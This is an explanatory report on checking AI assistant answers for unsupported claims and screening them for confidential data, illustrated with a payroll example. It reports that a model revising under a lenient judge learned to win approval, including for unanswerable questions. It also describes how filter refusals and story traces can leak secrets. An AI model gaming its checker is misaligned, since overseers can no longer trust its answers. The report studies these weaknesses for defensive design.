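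The older SAFE method (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) always runs five searches and reads only the search-engine snippets. It can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is deep inside a document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

Fan and colleagues tested both methods against labels that two postgraduate students had agreed on. The students spent about ten hours on just over 120 claims from answers to research questions. The table shows the percentage of each method's verdicts that matched the students' labels.

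| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge and the human labels | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| OpenAI model with web search and the human labels | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE and the human labels | 94.0 | 81.8 |
| One student and the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |

The six-point lead over SAFE on content amounts to seven or eight claims, so its exact size is uncertain, but the explanation for it is convincing. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the text to work from. For example, one claim concerned the effect of certain hypothetical particles on a rare decay. The snippets showed only that the cited review was about those particles, so SAFE rejected the claim, which the full review supports.

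Most of the other disagreements were about how strict to be, which was also why the two students disagreed with each other. The judge rejected one claim about teaching because the cited book did not contain the sample questions the answer used as illustrations. It also rejected a real article because the citation ended at page 644 and the article ends at page 645. On law it was sometimes too lenient, and approved a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited case does not state. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its content verdicts on 100 legal claims, but the reviewer was assessing existing verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement.

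A company that copied this design would need to change the instruction that stops the judge from counting a claim as a hallucination when a website blocks it or fails to load. That rule is fair in a benchmark, because a model shouldn't lose points for a broken website. But before an answer goes to Erik, any claim the software couldn't check should count as unsupported.

### What each kind of check needs

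Other methods replace the judge's verdict with something cheaper, stricter or easier to prove.

| Method | What it needs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Short passages of evidence | A trained classifier found that a passage implies the claim |
| Language model as judge | Evidence and written instructions | A model considered the claim supported |
| Repeated samples | Several answers to the same question | The model keeps giving the same answer |
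| Exact lookup | A system of record, with the right row and field | The value equals the stored value |
| Formal logic | Rules that software has translated and people have tested | The claim follows from the translated rules |
| Conformal filter | Past answers with labelled claims | A chosen share of answers, on average, contain no unsupported claim |

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates the probabilities that a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The one in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares a claim with five retrieved sentences, one at a time. This is fast, but no single sentence implies that Maria got a 4.5% rise, because the two salaries are in different letters.

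*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) sets the best support against the strongest contradiction:

score(c) = max P(k implies c) − max P(k contradicts c)

where c is the claim and each maximum covers all the chunks k. Suppose the 2026 letter implies "Maria earns €58,000" with probability 0.97, and the 2025 letter contradicts it with probability 0.95. The score is 0.02, so an outdated letter almost cancels the correct one. This is useful as a warning that the files conflict, but the company should remove old letters before it lets such a score block answers.

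A language model acting as a judge can combine information from two letters and do the arithmetic, but its verdicts are less stable. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* repeated its original requests to a model judge and found that between 10% and 14% of the verdicts on individual claims changed, although the overall rates moved by at most four percentage points. This instability matters a good deal when the judge is checking a claim about one person's salary, even though it has little effect on a benchmark average.

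Repeated sampling needs no documents. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known version, asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of fabrication. A related measure, semantic entropy, first groups answers by meaning, so that "€58,000" and "58 thousand euros" count as the same, and then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If the assistant has no letter and guesses evenly among the eleven salaries in Maria's band, H is ln 11, or about 2.4. If all the answers agree, H is 0.

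But H is also 0 if the assistant has only the 2025 letter and answers €55,500 every time. Models can repeat claims they made up, too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT, asked again for its sources, gave the same invented titles with different years. Sampling therefore only catches errors that vary between answers. The company also shouldn't show users the agreement score, because Tom could infer from a high score that the figure he received probably came from a document.

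Exact lookup is the strongest check for a salary. Software extracts "employee 4471" and "€58,000" from the claim, reads the payroll row and compares the two numbers. The result is certain if the database is correct and the software has picked the right person and field. References are harder to look up because titles and authors' names vary. Rao and colleagues cite a system by Yuan and colleagues that verified references with 97% accuracy on a constructed benchmark but only 90% on real cases.

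### One comparison, and what accuracy hides

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same 563 questions and answers about policy documents. They ran each method three times, which gave 1,689 decisions per method. About two thirds of the answers were correct. They made most of the wrong ones by altering correct answers, for example by deleting a condition. All figures are percentages.

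| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic, three translations must agree | 42.4 | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 54.6 | 35.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended reasoning | 67.0 | 55.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FACTS whole-answer instructions | 75.5 | 87.6 | 49.1 |
| MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model | 78.0 | 84.4 | 34.9 |
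| SelfCheckGPT | 83.8 | 86.3 | 21.1 |

Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a method. Claude with extended reasoning scored 67.0%, the same as a program that approved every answer would, but it approved only 8.8% of the wrong answers. SelfCheckGPT had the highest accuracy but approved about one wrong answer in five. The instructions mattered as much as the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 6.3% of the wrong answers with one set of instructions and 49.1% with another.

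Nearly all the researchers work at Amazon, which sells the formal-logic method. Artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own. The comparison doesn't include semantic entropy or a conformal filter.

### Rules translated into logic

Amazon's product, Automated Reasoning checks, turns a policy document into logical rules in advance. When an answer arrives, language models translate it into premises P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C. A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares them with the rules M:

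- valid: M and P together imply C
- invalid: M and P together imply that C is false
- satisfiable: C could be true or false

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The obvious calculation agrees with the chatbot:

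($37.50 × 0.60 + $10) × 1.10 = $35.75

But the park also sells credits worth $1 each for $0.60. A visitor who uses them gets only 25% off, which makes the fee $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay, so the total is

($9 + $23.125) × 1.10 = $35.34

and the visitor can get in. The solver found this case and marked the answer as satisfiable, because "no" doesn't follow from the rules. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer.

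In AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), Amazon's cloud division advertised the product with the figure in that title. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still promised "up to 99% accuracy" in June. In the comparison above, its accuracy was 42.4%. The figure above 99% in the research paper is for what An and colleagues call soundness:

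soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure of accuracy. This one approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong, and withheld approval from 962 of the 1,131 correct answers. An and colleagues defend this choice for banks and hospitals, where a false approval does more harm than a referral to a human, but a customer who read "99% accuracy" would probably not expect these results.

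Human review of the rules helps. After reviewers spent several hours on an airline's refund policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test covered only 62 decisions, so the true rate of wrong approvals may well be above zero.

The logical proof also covers only what is in the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check may mark the claim valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. Erik could use this method for questions where several conditions interact, such as whether Maria qualifies for a sabbatical. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so a lookup is faster for her salary, and it needs no translation into logic.

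### A statistical guarantee

A conformal filter gives each claim a score and deletes the claims that score below a threshold. It sets that threshold from past answers whose claims have labels, which is what allows it to promise an error rate. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that search several times before answering. They score a claim c in an answer to question x as

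R(c) = max s(x, d) × s(c, d)

where s is cosine similarity, the maximum covers all retrieved documents d, and negative scores become zero. For each labelled answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim. With n labelled answers and an allowed failure rate α, the standard rule takes the k-th smallest of those thresholds, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If new questions resemble the old ones and the labels are correct, then

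Pr(every claim left in a new answer is supported) ≥ 1 − α

Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time. For a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the check applies the strictest threshold required by any of the 30 answers to every new one. One bad answer among the 30 can therefore make the check remove most of what the system writes later.

The guarantee held at the 95% target, where 95.8% to 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers had any claims left.

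The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds because an empty answer, which contains nothing unsupported, counts as a success. In the worst of the six set-ups, only 9.7% of answers had any content left. In every set-up, at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim, and these answers can't be empty. So in the worst set-up, at least 2.8/9.7, or about 29%, of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. The 95% guarantee doesn't apply to the non-empty answers alone, which are the ones Erik cares about.

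The models in that test, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, are small and old. Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, repeated the experiment in October with the newer GPT-6 Luna and an agent that decides when to stop searching. Stricter targets again produced answers that were better supported but contained less information. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found the filter fragile when new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the evidence included irrelevant material.

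Similarity is as unreliable for checking numbers as for finding them, so the filter would tend to keep both "Maria earns €58,000" and "Maria earns €51,000" or delete both. A better score would help, and the conformal method works with any score.

### What one checker leaves, and what another adds

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 80 false claims and 45 true ones, so 45 of its 125 flags (36%) are mistaken. It releases 875 claims, of which 20 are false:

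20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

This is a big improvement on 10%, but long answers contain many claims. If Erik's two-page pay review contains 30 claims and the errors fall at random, the chance that all 30 are true is 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. Without the checker it would be about 4%.

The share of mistaken flags rises as the model makes fewer false claims. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same checker catches 8 of them and flags about 50 true claims, so 86% of its flags are mistaken. Staff who review those flags may stop taking them seriously.

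A company might add a second checker with the same error rates and withhold any claim that either one flags. The benefit depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes.

| Checkers | False claims released | True claims withheld | False share of released claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.39 | 10 | 71 | 1.2% |
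| Two, with identical errors | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

The added checker catches 16 of the remaining 20 false claims if its errors are independent of the first checker's, but none if both checkers make the same errors.

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one implied the other. That is the same decision a support check has to make. If each checker misses a share m of the false claims and their errors have correlation φ, both miss

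m² + φ × m(1 − m) = 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10

of them, which gives the 10 in the table. Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so checks on plain facts should be more accurate, but the models would probably still share errors.

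*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. Pairing the two most accurate models is therefore a poor way to get independent checks. Pairing a language model with a payroll lookup is better, because a database query can't misread a sentence the way a model can. The lookup and the model will still share an error if the payroll data is wrong.

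### Supported answers can be false or confidential

A support check compares a claim with a source but doesn't test whether the source is right. If a clerk typed €85,000 into Maria's letter by mistake, the check approves that figure and blocks the correct one. Rao and colleagues quote a 2022 warning by Menick and colleagues that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

A support check also passes a leaked salary, because the file supports it. The check can even make disclosure worse. Without it, Tom has no reason to trust a guess from the pay band, which is right only one time in eleven. If the software compares each guess with the payroll database and blocks the wrong ones, any figure that reaches Tom is correct, so a lucky guess becomes a reliable disclosure.

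The company can avoid this by having the check accept evidence only from documents that the person asking may read, D(u) in the earlier notation. No document that Tom may open states Maria's salary, so the check blocks wrong guesses, correct guesses and leaked figures. It may still pass a figure that Tom could work out from two team budgets, because documents he may read support it. It also relies on the same permissions as the search, so neither blocks a letter in an over-shared folder. The company still needs a separate check for confidential content.

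### Correcting an answer that fails

Deleting an unsupported claim is simple, but the remaining text can mislead. Suppose an answer says that Maria earns €58,000 and that €3,000 of this is a temporary allowance. If the check can't confirm the allowance and the software deletes that claim, the remaining statement is true, but it leads Erik to think her base pay is higher than it is. Withholding the whole answer avoids this but tells him nothing.

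The alternative is to send the answer back for revision. AWS recommends releasing valid answers, asking the user for more information when an answer is ambiguous or depends on missing facts, and having the model rewrite any other answer, which is then checked again. An and colleagues tried repeated revision on questions about six businesses' policies. After three rounds, the share of answers that passed the logic check rose from 9% to 46%.

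A model can raise its approval rate by learning what the checker accepts, without improving its answers. An and colleagues tested this on their policy questions by using each of several checkers to guide up to ten rounds of revision. With a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge, approvals rose from 42.0% to 99.8%, and the judge approved answers to all 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. With the logic check, approvals rose only from 10.5% to 23.6% and included an answer to one of the 14. Revising with a lenient checker can therefore produce a confident answer where the documents have none. A company should limit the number of rounds, have a different kind of checker give the final verdict, and let the assistant abstain if the answer still fails.

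Correction works best when the check has a definite answer, such as whether a web address exists. Rao and colleagues collected the links cited by commercial models and research agents (systems that search repeatedly and write long reports). They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had never stored it. The ten systems, mostly from 2025, invented between 3% and 13% of their links.

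Research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounts for the gap, with 13.3% of its links invented. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect the internals of either system.

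They then gave three newer or similar models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The table shows the percentage of links that didn't work.

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

These are large gains for a tool of 83 lines of code. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it, so the rates after correction are somewhat too low. When the researchers opened 600 such links from uncorrected answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead after correction, the unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to the rates.

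Even a working link may not support the claim beside it. Rao and colleagues cite Wallat and colleagues' finding that for up to 57% of citations in retrieval-based answers, the model had written from memory and then picked a document that seemed to match. A model told to replace a dead link could easily do the same. Each replacement needs its own content check, which is harder than checking that the link works, as HalluHard's results with web search showed.

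The model also has to act on the result. In an early trial, the small model gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work. Software can delete dead links without the model's help.

For confidential facts, the feedback sent to the model needs a permission check. A message such as "payroll shows €58,000, not €51,000" is ideal for correcting an answer to Erik, but in a conversation with Tom it would put Maria's real salary into the context of a model that previously had no access to it. If Tom fails the permission check, the software should send the model no figure and give Tom the same reply whether the model's guess was right or wrong.

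## Screening answers for confidential content

If Maria's pay letter is in a folder shared with too many people, neither the search nor the support check will keep her salary from Tom, and only a disclosure filter can still stop the leak.

### Four ways to recognise a secret

The simplest filter compares each answer with a list of known secrets. For salaries, the list can come from payroll. If an employee named Lindqvist earns €58,000, the filter blocks any answer in which "Lindqvist" appears near "58,000". It should require both, because blocking "58,000" everywhere would also block an answer about a €58,000 office refit. It also has to convert "58k" and "fifty-eight thousand" to the same number before comparing.

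The list is a security risk because it gathers every secret in one place. A company can store only hashes, which are scrambled versions that nobody can reverse directly. Hashing protects a long random password, but a thief could hash all 61 salaries from €30,000 to €90,000 in steps of €1,000 and see which one matches Maria's entry.

A second kind of filter looks for patterns, such as the format of payment card numbers. Most have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so only one random 16-digit number in ten passes this check. This kind of filter catches secrets that nobody has listed, but it doesn't help much with Maria's salary, which looks like any other sum of money, or with a diagnosis, which has no fixed form.

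Trained detectors are usually small language models that label each piece of text as part of a name, an address, an account number and so on. They also use the surrounding words, so "my card number is" makes a detector more likely to flag the digits that follow.

Finally, a larger language model can act as a judge, using the answer, the identity of the person asking and the company's rules to decide whether that person should have the information. It can recognise that "Maria is €2,000 below the middle of her pay band" gives away her exact salary. But software can determine more reliably whether the person asking may know her salary, by looking up their permissions.

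### Misses and false alarms

Published error rates vary widely with the filter, the kind of secret and the test. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five filters on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages and separately counted how many highly sensitive details, such as religion, health and criminal offences, each filter found. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared a detector they built at Cisco with others. They set each detector to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations for any one type of identifier.

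The phone-number figure below comes from *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), which covers matches in the Pile, a large collection of training text. The developers of OpenAI's free detector, Privacy Filter, tested it in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), and an outside researcher tested it in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026).

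| Filter and test | Secrets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (largely patterns), highly sensitive details | 93% | Not reported separately |
| Pattern rules, phone numbers in the Pile | Not measured | 78% of matches |
| Cisco, NVIDIA and Fastino detectors, card numbers, first benchmark | 2%, 32% and 43% | At most 0.1% of conversations |
| The same detectors, card numbers, second benchmark | 0.3%, 0.3% and 2.5% | At most 0.1% of conversations |
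| Privacy Filter, passwords and keys in program code | 3.5% | 25% of flagged text |
| Privacy Filter, English financial documents | 51% | 36% of flags |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, highly sensitive details | 26% and 23% | Not reported separately |

The false-alarm figures use different denominators. Even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of conversations, most of its flags can be wrong when fewer than 0.1% of conversations contain real card numbers.

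NVIDIA's detector missed almost a third of the card numbers in one benchmark and almost none in a second. NVIDIA made the second benchmark and trained the detector on another part of it, which probably explains much of the difference. A company's own files will resemble neither benchmark, so a vendor's published miss rate is a poor guide to how its detector will perform on those files.

Miss rates also depend on what counts as a secret. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of the social security numbers in the first benchmark by their own definition, but the same output found only 24% by the benchmark's original labels. The original labels count strings even when the surrounding text doesn't show what they are, such as the passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Leaving such strings unflagged reduces false alarms, but it also lets real passport numbers leak when the text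 doesn't identify them.

In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found 71% of passwords and keys when a clue such as "my password is" came first, but only 36% when the secret stood alone. This matters for chatbots because an assistant asked for a password may reply with only the password, leaving the clue in the question. The filter should therefore check the question and answer together.

Privacy Filter has eight categories, including names, account numbers and passwords, but none for salaries. Given "Maria Lindqvist earns €58,000", it would probably hide her name and leave the amount. Tom would still know whose salary it was, because he asked about Maria. Similarly, in Uppala's results on financial documents, the detector was good at finding formatted account numbers but missed details written as prose, such as descriptions of benefits.

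On a set of artificial medical consultations, Uppala counted about two thirds of Privacy Filter's flags as mistakes. But according to de Bourcy and colleagues, that benchmark counts only the personal details of the person asking the medical question, so a correctly flagged detail about a relative scores as a false alarm.

The large language models did best on sensitive details and on partial mentions, such as a surname with an initial. GPT-4.1 found 78% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, while Presidio found 2%. However, Vats and colleagues asked the models to find personal information, not to decide who should receive it.

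The second task may be harder to define. When two people checked how sensitive the benchmark's details were, they agreed only modestly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge told to block "sensitive" information would face the same ambiguity. The company should therefore give it a rule, such as "only payroll staff and an employee's own manager may see that employee's pay".

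### Opposite mistakes

A filter that matches known secrets blocks Maria's real salary but passes an invented one, while a check that the answer is supported by payroll records does the reverse. If every answer has to pass both, Tom gets no figure for her salary.

This works only if both blocks look the same to Tom. If the support check produces "I couldn't verify that figure" and the filter produces "That information is confidential", he can tell from the wording which figure is true.

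Pattern filters have a different weakness, which is that they can flag an invented secret if it has the same form as a real one. Suppose a programmer asks the assistant for a sample configuration file, and the assistant makes up a realistic access key. The filter flags the key, and security staff may shut down working systems, search weeks of logs and warn customers about a leak that never happened. De Bourcy and colleagues list placeholders and sample credentials among the harmless text that Privacy Filter can mistake for secrets.

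A check digit helps only a little. It rules out nine in ten random card numbers, but a model can still produce one that passes. Hsu and Berlin designed their detector to flag invalid numbers too, leaving the decision to later software. For access keys, that software can compare the flagged key with those the company has issued. The result should go to the security team, not to the person who asked, because it would confirm whether the key was real.

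### When a block confirms a guess

If a filter blocks only true statements, users can infer that any statement it blocks is true. Suppose Tom asks whether Maria earns €51,000 and the assistant says no. He then asks about €58,000 and gets a refusal. Tom can infer from the refusal that Maria earns €58,000, even though the filter kept the figure out of the answer.

He doesn't have to try every salary in turn. A question such as whether she earns more than €60,000 divides the possibilities, and a refusal or a normal reply works as a yes or a no. Since n such answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, finding one value among N takes about

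n = log₂ N

answers, rounded up. The eleven salaries in Maria's band need four. The 61 salaries between €30,000 and €90,000 need six, and even the million possible six-digit codes need only 20.

A filter that stops a model from repeating its training text can reveal the text it blocks. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) added 1,000 private keys to such a filter's blocklist and recovered about 90% of them. The model, GPT-Neo, had never trained on those keys, so they came entirely from the filter's behaviour. The researchers also used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to work out that Copilot's training data probably ended in October 2021.

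The attack took roughly 340,000 queries per key, so a limit on the number of queries would have made it impractical. Such a limit would barely protect Maria, because six questions about pay would look like ordinary use. Training the model with differential privacy doesn't help either. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the training, while the filter's reaction can depend entirely on one record in its list.

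### Refusing without looking at the secret

Database researchers worked on this problem long before today's chatbots. In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim considered systems that answer questions about groups and refuse any that would expose an individual. Those refusals can themselves leak information, as the title of the journal version, *Denials leak information* (2013), indicates.

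Suppose the assistant may give Tom the highest salary in a group, as long as he can't work out what any one person earns. He asks about Maria's team of four and gets €58,000. He then asks for the highest salary among the other three. The true answer is €57,500, which would show that the €58,000 was Maria's, so the system refuses.

But the refusal reveals the same thing. If a colleague had also earned €58,000, the second answer would have been €58,000 again, and the system would have given it because it exposes nobody. So Tom can work out from the refusal that Maria has the highest salary, and he already knows the amount.

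The remedy is to decide whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows:

decision = g(who is asking, earlier questions and answers, the new question)

Maria's salary is not an input to g. Anyone can see from the first answer and the wording of the second question that some possible answers would reveal her salary. The system therefore refuses the second question whatever the true figure is. Tom could have predicted the refusal himself, which is what "simulatable" means, so it gives him no new information.

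The rule is simpler for questions about one person's pay. Tom has no right to see any colleague's salary, and he knows that, so the assistant can refuse all such questions from him without looking up the figure.

| Tom asks | If the filter blocks only true values | If the rule ignores the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Does Maria earn €58,000? | "I can't share that" | "I can't answer questions about a colleague's pay" |
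| Does Maria earn €51,000? | "No" | "I can't answer questions about a colleague's pay" |
| Does Karin Holm, who doesn't exist, earn €58,000? | "There is no such employee" | "I can't answer questions about a colleague's pay" |

The third row matters a great deal for a clinic, where confirming that someone is a patient is already a disclosure, but little for a company whose staff directory is public.

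The refusals also have to take the same amount of time. If one arrives immediately and another takes three seconds because the software first checks payroll, Tom can tell them apart. The assistant shouldn't display half an answer and then withdraw it. A filter on the finished answer is still useful for catching salaries in replies to other questions, but when it blocks a reply, the refusal shouldn't reveal which words triggered it.

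This protection makes the assistant less helpful to people with honest questions. If a rumour spreads that Maria earns €90,000, the assistant can't tell Tom it is false, because if it denied false rumours, people could infer that the ones it didn't deny were true. If Erik misspells her name, he gets the general refusal and may conclude that he has lost his access. A broad rule could even block the chief executive's published salary unless the company lists such exceptions in advance. The refusal can at least name someone in payroll to contact, as long as the wording is always the same.

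The system also refuses some group questions whose true answers would have been harmless. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that a system can audit questions about totals on large databases with few refusals, so a large organisation may lose few harmless answers, though small teams like Maria's are likely to lose more. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different method, which calculates what each refusal reveals and accounts for it when auditing later questions.

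### Copies that are not exact

A filter can also miss a secret that the answer conveys in different words. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every sufficiently long run of words copied exactly from a model's training text. The models still produced near-copies with a spelling error, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

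The researchers also counted near-copies in the output of unfiltered models. In the worst case, this doubled the number of memorised passages found, so a filter for exact copies would have missed up to half. The researchers warn that their automatic measure of similarity can overcount or undercount.

These results concern older models and text from training. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy involves much more than memorisation, considers the threat from word-for-word repetition of training data overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. That is reassuring for a detail that appeared once on an obscure web page, but not for a pay letter in the model's context, which the model can read without having to remember it.

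An answer can easily reveal a salary by accident without stating it exactly. "Maria's 4.5% rise brought her up from €55,500" gives her salary to within a few euros, and a filter looking for "58,000" would miss it. A language model could do the arithmetic and block the sentence. But some traces of a secret aren't statements that anyone could check.

### Traces in unrelated writing

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether a secret in a model's context affects unrelated writing. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The 15 words included "lighthouse", "violin", "patience" and "invoice". No story contained its secret word, so a filter that searched for the word would have passed them all.

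The same model then tried to identify the secrets from the stories. In one test, it saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. In another, it had up to 20 attempts to name the secret from a single story. The researchers repeated the first test with stories by models that had been told more firmly to avoid themes, images or words associated with the secret.

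| Model | Right story picked, told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, told to avoid the subject | Word named, told not to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
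| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Some of the traces were obvious. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. With "violin", Sonnet described a stringed instrument and its bow.

The firmer instruction pushed the stories away from the secret, which was also detectable. Told to avoid "patience", Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and drives at over 90. A reader looking for patience would pick the other story, which is why most scores in the third column are far below 50%. Someone who knew about the instruction could reverse the reader's choices, which would turn GPT-5.4's 8.8% into 91.2%. DeepSeek was the exception, with a score close to chance.

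Sonnet's avoidance of the secret word was particularly easy to detect. Under the firmer instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whichever other word was the secret, but wrote about a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse". Anyone who read the whole set could have identified the secret from the missing lighthouse.

Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to process the secret in order to avoid it. A story involves many small choices, such as the setting, the characters and the images, and several options are often almost equally likely. The secret can then tip the balance towards one option or away from it. The researchers did not look inside the models, but several other results fit this explanation:

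- Short jokes revealed nothing, because they left little to choose. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.
- Very small models left little or no trace, while larger models in the same two families reached 83% to 84%.
- When the researchers also gave Llama 4 a decoy word to focus on, detection of the real secret fell to 51%, and the decoy became detectable at 71%. The decoy gave Sonnet no such protection.

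Other models could also read the traces. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did. In the five models tested this way, the traces were stronger when the secret was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. Developers who put retrieved documents in the user's message may therefore be increasing the risk.

Each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 420 comparisons, but it is less precise than it would be if those comparisons were independent. They reuse the same 15 stories per model, so one unusual story affects many of them. Gemini's 44.6% could easily be due to chance. The main finding is more reliable because it also appeared with other word lists, although the traces were weaker with randomly chosen nouns, for which Opus scored 62.6%.

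The secrets were single words in very short prompts, with little else to influence the story. A reply about holiday entitlement leaves the model much less choice than a story does, so the experiment is more relevant to long, open-ended writing, such as a staff newsletter drafted while the plan to close the Lyon office is in the context. The draft might dwell on farewells, or mention every office except Lyon. No sentence in it would be confidential, so a filter would have nothing to block.

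Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that ordinary answers can carry traces of a secret in the model's context even when the model refuses to state it. The dependable protection is to keep the secret out of the context, for example by checking permissions before retrieval.

### Do filters stop most accidents?

A company could reasonably reply that its staff won't study the newsletter for hidden themes. It could argue that most accidental disclosures are plain statements, so a filter that catches those is well worth having.

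There is good evidence that plain disclosures are common. Holtzman and West cite a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models revealed private information 39% to 57% of the time, even when instructed to protect it. The models are old, but the result shows why an instruction alone is not enough. Subtle traces often reveal little. In the story experiment, the reader named the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts, but in only 2 of 210 when the writer had the firmer instruction.

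The reply is therefore convincing for secrets that a filter can recognise reliably, such as salaries on a list or card numbers in text similar to the detector's training data, but much less convincing for diagnoses and unannounced plans. At the rates in *REDACT*, if an assistant disclosed 100 highly sensitive details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would miss about 23 and Presidio about 93. Whether a filter stops "most" accidents depends on which filter the company buys and what it needs to protect.

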